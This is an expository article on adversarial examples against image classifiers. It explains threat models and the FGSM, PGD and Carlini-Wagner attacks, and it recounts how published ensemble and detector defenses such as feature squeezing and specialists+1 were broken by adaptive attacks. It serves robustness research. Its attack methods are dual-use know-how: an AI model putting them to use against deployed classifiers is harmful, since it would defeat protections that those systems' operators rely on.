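# Attacks on published defenses against adversarial examples: ensembles and overstated robustness

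## Adversarial examples and what a robustness score shows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can change those values so little that a person sees no difference and still make the classifier return a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which change the training, the architecture or the handling of inputs and are meant to make such errors rarer. They usually report a defense's success as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack.

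Published robustness scores have often proved too high. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defense, although only about one paper re-tests old defenses for every ten that propose new ones. Some of the refuted defenses were ensembles, which combine several models in the hope that an attacker cannot fool them all at once. Carlini and colleagues attributed much of the problem to testing. Researchers find it hard to attack their own defenses well, and a weak attack produces an inflated score.

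Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network return a chosen wrong label, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51% even though the digits were barely readable. The changed images often misled other networks too. In one comparison of six MNIST models, they did so 2% to 87% of the time, depending on the pair.

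### Threat models

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what changes the attacker may make. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

The permitted change usually takes the form of a bound, written epsilon or ε, on the distance between the original image x and the changed image x′. Under the L-infinity norm, distance means the largest change to any single pixel value:

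$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Under the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255, a common choice, the attacker can change every value in the image by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

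Real attackers need not stay within such bounds. They can rotate a picture or alter part of it beyond recognition. Carlini and colleagues concede that the bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them because the bounds make claims precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails under a tiny bounded change will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom.

A white-box attacker has the defended model's weights and code. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and either queries the model and observes its outputs or relies on transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on their own model and tries them on the target. This works better when the examples fool several source models at once. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, because designers cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. Cryptographers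 call this assumption Kerckhoffs' principle. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

The threat model also applies to attackers. If a paper claims robustness to changes of L2 size 1.5, an adversarial example with a change of size 3 may be useful, but it does not refute the claim.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to addition. Take a classifier that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the products, so that its score is w·x and the sign of the score decides between two classes. An attacker who may move each value by ε shifts the score most by moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign, η = ε sign(w). The shift is

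$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where m is the average size of a weight. No single value moves by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image and an average weight size of 0.01, it comes to 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Each value contributes only about 0.0003.

An image with a score of 0.4 therefore changes sides with room to spare. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the exact step that turns a score s into −s: move every value against its weight by 2|s| divided by the sum of the weight sizes. Here that is 0.8/30.72, or about 6.6/255. Random noise fails because its contributions cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less than under the computed change. (The growth with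 n does assume that m stays put. A model with more inputs might well learn smaller weights.)

It is less settled whether the same arithmetic explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because common networks are designed to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found some support for this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the score for the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that an image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces of the network, and that the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper took this as a refutation of the linear account. Both findings can be true, since the score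 can rise steadily along a line that crosses many small pieces. The linear account is exact for linear models and only a rough guide for deep networks, though it did lead to a fast attack.

### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It needs a loss, the number that training tries to keep low and that rises as the model gives the correct label y a smaller probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

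$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. For a linear model the step is exact. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25 to a logistic regression that distinguished threes from sevens, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM relies on the assumption that the gradient at x still points the right way at the edge of the permitted region, which may not hold. Carlini and colleagues stress that its inventors never meant it to measure robustness.

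Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test under L-infinity bounds.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
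4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range of valid pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. Optionally, start again from new random points and keep any result that the model gets wrong.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on a 0–255 scale. If a pixel's original value was 100 and the run started it at 105, it would go to 107, then to 109, and step 4 would return it to 108.

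Their case for PGD was empirical. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the runs ended at many different points with very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated points with higher loss that such a search would miss.

The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from a different question. PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for an error; Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t. They minimize

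$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with every pixel of } x+\delta \text{ in } [0,1]$$

where f is a margin loss:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Z(x′) lists the model's logits, the raw class scores that softmax converts into probabilities. Suppose "cat" has the highest logit, 9, and the attacker wants "truck", whose logit is 6. The attack works to close this margin of 3. With κ = 0 it stops once the two logits are equal, while with κ = 5 it continues until "truck" leads by 5. Adversarial examples that are misclassified with more confidence transfer better to other models.

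The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective, and if it is too large, distance has little effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner found c with 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps. They kept pixel values valid by optimizing a free variable w and setting x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. Their L2 version squares the distance term.

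Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the loss function f, and the best needed about a third of the distortion that the worst did. The worst was cross-entropy, which most earlier attacks used, so the choice of loss alone can make a model look more robust than it is. Many testers now take only the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack and run it inside PGD, as Mądry and colleagues did for the rows marked "CW" in their results. In a table of scores, "CW" can therefore mean either the original attack or PGD with the margin loss.

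### Adversarial training

The same attacks can supply training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean images and fresh FGSM examples, and its error rate under FGSM dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. A random change of the same size during training did almost nothing. Mądry and colleagues later wrote the general aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

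In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change to an image that most increases the model's loss, and in the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep that loss low on average. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. If the true inner maximum were small for every image, no permitted attack could succeed. But PGD only approximates that maximum and can underestimate it, so a trained network has this guarantee only to the extent that PGD found the worst case.

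The quality of the inner attack matters a lot in adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks learned to handle such examples but had no robustness against PGD.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. Nobody can check every permitted change. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows for roughly 10 to the power 3,780 versions of the image, and an attack tries perhaps a few thousand. An error on any of these shows that the image is not robust, but if none causes an error, the image may be robust or the attack may have missed a version that would. The measured score counts the image as a success in both cases, so it can't be lower than the true robust accuracy but may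 be higher.

Mądry and colleagues' table for CIFAR-10 shows the upper bound on a network's robustness falling as the attack gets stronger. Their adversarially trained network labeled 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. A tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated its robustness by at least ten points.

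A mathematical proof instead gives a lower bound on robustness. It shows that no change below a certain size can cause an error on the particular images it covers. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available. In 2019, though, the methods mostly needed networks designed for the purpose and could certify robustness only to small changes, so most claims relied on attacks.

When a tester runs several attacks, the bound tightens only if the results are combined image by image. Suppose a classifier gets all of 1,000 test images right. Attack A then fools it on 400 of them and attack B on 500, and 350 images fall to both. Reported separately, A leaves 60% and B leaves 50%, and it is tempting to quote the 50%. But the images that fall to at least one attack number 400 + 500 − 350 = 550. Only 450 survive both, so robust accuracy is at most 45%. As a formula, with "correct" equal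 to 1 when the model labels the attacked image rightly and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \min_{a}\; \mathrm{correct}(a(x))$$

A third attack could lower the 45% further and could not raise it.

This is why a defender must show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A valid attack is also easy to verify. Anyone with the original images, the changed images and the defended model can confirm that the changes stay within the bound, that the true labels still apply and that the model's answers are wrong, however the attacker found the changed images.

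A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because it can miss adversarial examples that exist. This happened with defensive distillation, an early defense that trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs. Existing attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation had mainly made the numbers entering the softmax step very large. They scaled those numbers back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

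### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, a defect that makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for the special case in which the defense's design causes the defect. In both cases, FGSM and PGD rely on these gradients, so they miss adversarial examples and the robustness score comes out too high.

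*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed how training on single-step examples can cause masking unintentionally. A network can reach a low loss on such examples either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface that bends so sharply near each training image that the single step produces a harmless example. In a large image classifier trained this way, one-step and multi-step attacks chose almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the ordinary network. The surface had not gone flat, since the gradients were larger on average than before. A single-step attack with full access to the model caused errors on 26.6% of images, whereas examples computed on a different, undefended network and transferred to the model caused errors on 36.3%. The attacker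 with full access did worse despite having more information, so they must have used that information badly.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defense using knowledge of how it works. The attacker considers why existing attacks might fail against that defense and changes the loss, the gradient computation or the search accordingly. For example, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for a step that has no usable gradient, or average gradients over many runs of a randomized defense. A known attack run with its default settings is not adaptive, because those settings were tuned on other models.

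Athalye and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues after them, describe signs that a test has gone wrong:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** PGD with many steps should do at least as well as FGSM, so it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** This is the reversal that Tramèr and colleagues found. It is worth checking image by image, since averages can hide it.
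- **Random search finds errors that gradients miss.** Sampling 100,000 or so random points around an image is a crude method and should turn up nothing new.
- **A larger ε does not produce more errors.** Every change permitted under a small bound is also permitted under a large one.
- **An attack without any bound falls short of 100% success.** With no limit, the attacker can simply replace the picture with one of another class.
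- **Doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy.** The attack had not finished, and the reported score is too high by an unknown amount.
- **The score is impossible.** With ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into uniform gray, so no classifier can beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, *Understanding Adversarial Training*, that reports 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

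Passing all of these checks does not prove that a defense is robust. Carlini and colleagues expect that some worthless defenses would pass every item on their list, and they warn readers not to treat it as a procedure to follow.

### Ensembles and "Madry-style" attacks

The word "ensemble" has three uses in this literature, and they have little to do with one another.

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in the paper of that name, trains a single new model on clean images, adversarial examples computed on the model itself, and adversarial examples supplied by an ensemble of pretrained models. The new model cannot weaken the ensemble's examples by changing its own loss surface, because the ensemble is fixed. After training, the new model makes predictions without the ensemble.

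A prediction ensemble is a defense that combines the answers of several models, or several layers of one model, by voting or averaging, so an attacker has to make the combined answer wrong. The hope is that a change that misleads one member will not mislead the others, but this is doubtful because adversarial examples transfer readily between models.

Testers also use "ensemble" to mean a fixed set of attacks that they run together to test a defense. They count an image as robust only if it survives every attack in the set. The word appears in this sense in the title of the paper that introduced AutoAttack, a widely used package of this kind.

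"Madry-style attack" is also ambiguous. It usually means PGD with a random start under an L-infinity bound, as in the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. But it could refer to the attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry. Those attacks, some of them on prediction ensembles, were tailored to each defense, and plain PGD was often only the starting point.

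Mądry and colleagues made one remark about ensemble adversarial training, in the related-work section of their 2017 paper. They wrote that it does not protect against white-box attackers, because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way, but they gave no figures. The remark does not contradict Tramèr and colleagues' main claim that the method makes networks robust to black-box attacks.

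## Combined detectors, attacked in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations of defenses and got past all three. Researchers had by then published many defenses that each stopped some attacks, and it was natural to hope that several together would stop most. All three combinations try to detect adversarial examples and reject them, which looks easier than labeling them correctly.

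They distinguish two attackers, both with white-box access. A static adversary doesn't know about the defense and runs existing attacks on the undefended classifier, while an adaptive adversary tailors the attack to the defense. The designers of the first two combinations had reported success only against static adversaries.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, He and colleagues drew 100 test images at random and dropped those the classifier already got wrong. They attacked the rest with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, changing its loss to suit each defense. That attack has no fixed bound on distortion, so a high success rate alone means little. The average L2 distortion, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, is more informative. If a combination were strong, the attacker would have to change images much more to beat it than to beat its best component.

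### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed comparing a classifier's answer on an image with its answers on simplified copies. One copy has fewer color levels: at 1 bit, every pixel value below 0.5 becomes 0 and the rest become 1. The other copy has passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, and the filter removes large changes to a few. The detector's score is the largest L1 distance between the probabilities g(x) for the original and those for a squeezed copy:

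$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \|g(x) - g(s_k(x))\|_1$$

If the classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 1, but gives the squeezed image 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. The detector rejects any image whose score exceeds a threshold.

In a follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reported that even a detector with only the median filter told clean images from adversarial ones with 98.80% accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, where it also rejected a fifth of the clean images. They did not consider adaptive attackers, though they expected adaptation to be "non-trivial".

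He et al. first attacked each squeezer alone. The median filter was easy to attack because they could build it into the model and compute gradients through it. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they ran the optimizer on the classifier without rounding. After each optimizer step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier got the rounded version wrong. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful adversarial example closest to the original image.

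For the joint detector they ran two copies of the classifier in parallel, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and gave the optimizer gradients from both equally. The rounded copy supplied no gradient but still counted toward the score. They kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold at which Xu and colleagues had obtained their best accuracy on MNIST. The attack succeeded on every image in each of these tests:

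| Defense | Dataset | Distortion, undefended | Distortion, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit color | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| 3×3 median filter | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| 1-bit color and 2×2 median filter | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| 3-bit color | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median filter | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| 3-bit color and 2×2 median filter | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the attacker needed 23% more distortion to fool the combined detector than to fool 1-bit color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had a lower average score than the clean ones (0.168 against 0.225), so lowering the detection threshold would have rejected many clean images too.

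On CIFAR-10, the combination appears easier to beat than 3-bit color alone, which can hardly be true. An image that beats the joint detector gets a wrong label, and its rounded copy must get nearly the same probabilities, so it will almost always beat the rounding defense too. The attack on rounding had no gradient to follow and probably missed closer adversarial examples. If so, 0.945 overstates the distortion an attacker needs to beat rounding alone, and the MNIST figure of 3.86 may be too high for the same reason. The comparison between the combination and its best component is therefore only approximate.

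Whether a distortion of 4.76 is small for an MNIST digit is also debatable. Warren He and colleagues call it "still very small", but Carlini, one of those colleagues, wrote with Wagner in the same year that people begin to notice the changes at about 3.81. The attack on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, since its distortion of 0.601 is about a third of that produced by changing every value by 8/255.

### A reply and a simpler attack

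Xu and colleagues responded in the final version of their paper by running He and colleagues' code against their own MNIST classifier, with a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one. The untargeted attack now succeeded on 68% of images, and two targeted versions succeeded on 44% and 24%. Making the rounding cutoff random lowered the untargeted rate to 17%, though an attacker who planned for three cutoffs raised it to 46.5%.

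They also objected that an attacker who can change an image without limit can always force an error by making it unrecognizable. When they clipped the adversarial changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common L-infinity bound for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted attacks succeeded on none.

The objection is fair, but the clipping test is a poor way to settle it. The attack minimized L2 distance and so changed some pixels a lot. The largest change in each image averaged at least 0.79, and clipping removes much of that. An attacker who planned for the limit of 0.3 per pixel could spread the change over all 784 pixels and reach an L2 distance of 8.4, well above 4.76. However, rounding at 0.5 undoes any change of 0.3 to a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8, which covers most of an MNIST image, so the detector may be hard to beat under that limit. Xu and colleagues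 tested no adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, where rounding alters pixels much less, because they lacked a TensorFlow version of another filter that their detector used there.

Judging by Xu and colleagues' own results, an attacker might have had an easier way to evade the detectors. In tests against static attacks, the final joint detectors caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. But on CIFAR-10 they caught only 21% of the successful examples from FGSM, the oldest and crudest of the eleven attacks, compared with at least 98% from the Carlini-Wagner attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM examples evaded detection because FGSM makes larger changes, while squeezing works best on small ones.

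Sharma and Chen (2018) confirmed this in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They attacked 100 images per dataset, using the final detectors' classifiers and thresholds, and raised κ, the lead that the wrong label must have. With κ = 10, the value in Xu and colleagues' tests, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack never got past the MNIST detector. With κ = 40, it succeeded 87% of the time, and a variant that also penalizes the sum of absolute changes succeeded 97% of the time. On CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded 100% of the time at κ = 70.

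Neither attack's loss includes a term for the detector, so even a static adversary can beat feature squeezing by aiming for higher confidence. Higher confidence requires more distortion, about 2.7 to 2.8 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the largest pixel change at κ = 40 averaged more than 0.8, so this result doesn't settle the question about the 0.3 bound.

### Specialists+1

Abbasi and Gagné designed the second combination, an ensemble of many specialists and one generalist that chooses among all the classes. For each class, they ran FGSM and identified the most common wrong labels, which together made up 80% of the errors. They trained one specialist on those classes and another on all the remaining ones, which gives 20 specialists for ten digits.

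If the generalist and every specialist that can recognize a given class choose that class, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise, it averages all 21 outputs, which lowers the confidence. A user can then reject images with low confidence. The designers expected that no attack would fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once, and they found that three static attacks produced lower confidence.

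He and colleagues chose a random target class t for each MNIST image and added up the attack loss J over every classifier F_j whose set of classes U_j includes t:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j:\, t \in U_j} J(F_j(x'), t)$$

They counted an attack as successful only if the ensemble classified the image as t with confidence above 0.9997, its average on clean images. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 3.87. For comparison, they attacked a single generalist, using its own average confidence on clean images, 0.9990, as the threshold. That took a distortion of 3.65, so the ensemble increased the distortion needed by 6%, and its slightly higher threshold may account for part of the increase. The specialists did not help even in the cases Abbasi and Gagné designed them for. When the target was a class often confused with the true one, as it was for 33 images, the average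 distortion was only 3.06.

The June 2017 preprint reported a distortion of 2.50 and an increase of 81.2% instead. It measured confidence as the share of classifiers that voted for the winning class, so the attack only had to make the classifiers agree. Its figures imply a baseline of about 1.38, which matches the untargeted attack on the undefended classifier in the squeezing tests, so it may have compared a targeted attack with an untargeted one. The published comparison is better matched, but the difference between its 6% and the preprint's 81% shows how much the apparent benefit of an ensemble depends on the baseline.

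### Ten detectors, attacked one at a time

For their third target, He and colleagues combined detectors that other teams had designed separately. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had just attacked these detectors and several others one at a time, covering ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one who does not know about the detector, one who knows it completely, and one who knows how the defender trained it but lacks its weights and the exact training data.

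In the table below, the figures for the attacker with full knowledge are average L2 distortions. An undefended MNIST classifier needed 2.05.

| Detection method | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | MNIST 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | Catches 98% on MNIST | MNIST 2.31 |
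| Separate network that examines an inner layer | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10 0.227, against 0.169 undefended |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Fails if the attacker leaves the later components alone |
| Classifier that uses only the leading components | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
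| Principal components of inner layers | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Already failed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Misses sets of 100 (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | Already failed |
| Density estimate on the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomized copies | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST 3.68, CIFAR-10 1.1 |
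| 3×3 blur before classification | Corrects 80% of low-confidence examples on MNIST | No increase |

The first principal-components method worked on MNIST because ordinary attacks slightly change the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in clean digits. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared on that dataset.

To attack a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier G with an extra class for "adversarial". Z lists the logits of the original N classes, and D is the detector's raw output, positive when it raises an alarm:

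$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

If the largest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class gets 12, so G chooses it. If D is −0.25, the extra class gets 6, and G chooses one of the original N classes instead. An attacker who makes G choose a wrong label among those N classes has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector, and can use the standard attack to do it.

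This recipe failed against the detector that uses dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network. The detector runs the randomized network 30 times and rejects images on which the outputs vary too much. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made with G. They traced the failure to the detector's use of probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so that no single constant c balanced the loss. They then dropped G and minimized the usual margin loss summed over many fixed random settings of the network. If every setting gives the same wrong label, the outputs no longer disagree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, which showed that the first attack had overstated the detector's robustness.

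Carlini and Wagner still rated the dropout detector the best of the ten and the only one they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it made the attacker change images about five times as much, but the changes remained invisible. Of the other nine, five added no robustness, three added a little, and the density estimate helped only on MNIST. An attacker without the detector's weights also did well. Against the extra-class method, examples computed on a substitute model trained on separate data succeeded 98% of the time.

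Seven of the ten methods had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them and tested their own versions. They found the detector on the inner layer hard to train, and its designers might have trained a better one. They released their code under a BSD license on a page titled *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*, so others can check the attacks.

### Three detectors joined

He and colleagues combined three of these ten on CIFAR-10: Gong and colleagues' network, which examines the image; Metzen and colleagues' network, which examines an inner layer; and Feinman and colleagues' density estimate. The combination rejects an image if any of the three detectors flags it. To attack it, He and colleagues set D(x) to the largest of the three detectors' outputs and reused G. Average distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, and the changes remained imperceptible.

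They suggested that the combination failed because adversarial examples transfer from one detector to another. To check, they attacked each detector alone and tried the results on the other two:

| Examples computed against | Also fool Gong | Also fool Metzen | Also fool Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Adversarial examples transfer well only to Feinman's detector, which Carlini and Wagner had already found useless on CIFAR-10. In 80% of their cases, it rated the adversarial image as more natural than the original. The combination was in effect a pair of detectors, and only about half of the examples transferred between those two. This shows that their weaknesses overlap, but it can't by itself explain why the joint attack did so well. The attack searched for images that passed all three detectors at once,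 so it did not depend on transfer. Such images exist close to the originals, even though most examples that fool one detector may fail on another.

The preprint treated transfer as the explanation, while the published version calls it "one possible reason". He et al. wrote that fooling the combination takes only slightly more distortion than fooling its strongest member, but they gave no distortions for the members alone. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, Metzen's detector raised distortion by 34% and Gong's by less than 5%. The combination's 60% increase suggests that joining the detectors added some robustness, though the two studies' undefended baselines differ (0.169 and 0.11).

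### From three combinations to a general claim

The attacks on feature squeezing and specialists+1 succeeded on all 100 sampled images, which is enough to conclude that they almost always work on the networks that He and colleagues tested. An attack that failed on 3% or more of all images would have less than about a 5% chance of succeeding on 100 in a row. The sample is less helpful for comparing distortions, because He and colleagues report averages without error bars, and a difference of 6% between two averages could be partly chance.

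The number of combinations tested matters more. One failure is enough to refute the idea that combining weak defenses always produces a strong one, and He and colleagues found three. But three failures cannot show that no combination would work, especially when several of the components added almost nothing on their own. None of the ensembles they tested had members that were each somewhat robust to adaptive attacks.

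The preprint concluded that combining weak defenses "does not significantly improve" robustness, whereas the published paper says that it "does not automatically improve" robustness and that future work may find an effective combination. Other researchers later proposed ensembles that vote or average, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked three of them in 2020.

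## Ensemble adversarial training and the attacks that lowered its accuracy

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to fix a flaw in a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. Their method trains a single network and uses an ensemble only during training. They claimed that it makes networks robust to black-box attacks and acknowledged that it does not stop white-box attacks. Their own tests supported the claim, but later transfer attacks reduced the accuracy of their best network from 73% to 22%.

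### The flaw in single-step training

PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so adversarial training with PGD costs many times as much as ordinary training. In 2017 this was a serious obstacle on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore used a single-step attack, Step-LL, to train Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. Step-LL is a variant of FGSM. It finds the label with the lowest score, y_LL, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that should make this label more likely:

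$$x' = x - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x), y_{LL})\big)$$

After training, the network h resisted single-step attacks. Multi-step attacks with access to its weights still fooled it, but multi-step examples computed on other networks rarely did. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio concluded that the network should also be robust against black-box attackers.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the error in this conclusion to the training objective. Instead of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause, single-step training minimizes the loss at one changed image, the one that the attack returns:

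$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(h(x'_{\text{step}}), y)\big]$$

That image depends on h, because the attack uses h's gradient, so a low loss can come from robustness or from gradient masking. In a robust network, no permitted change does much harm:

$$L(h(x'_{\text{step}}), y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h(x'), y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In a network with masked gradients, the single step misses harmful changes that exist nearby:

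$$L(h(x'_{\text{step}}), y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h(x'), y)$$

The objective does not favor the robust solution. Tramèr and colleagues call the other solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective by behaving in ways its designer did not intend.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" then tested whether adversarial training had made the model robust or had only weakened the single-step attack. On 1,000 images, the loss caused by the single-step attack, Step-LL, was 19% of the loss caused by an iterative attack for an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for an adversarially trained one. The iterative attack may not find the worst perturbation, so Step-LL's share of the maximum possible loss could be even lower.

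Transfer to another network gave better evidence that adversarial training had weakened the Step-LL attack itself. Step-LL examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% in Inception v4, a different, undefended network, while those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused only 31.1%. If training had only taught the network to resist Step-LL examples, examples computed on it should have remained as harmful to other networks as before.

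### A random first step

The misleading gradients occur close to the training images, so an attacker can avoid them by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, first moves every pixel value by α up or down at random and then spends the rest of the allowed change on one gradient step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I))$$

$$x' = \tilde{x} + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(h(\tilde{x}), y)\big)$$

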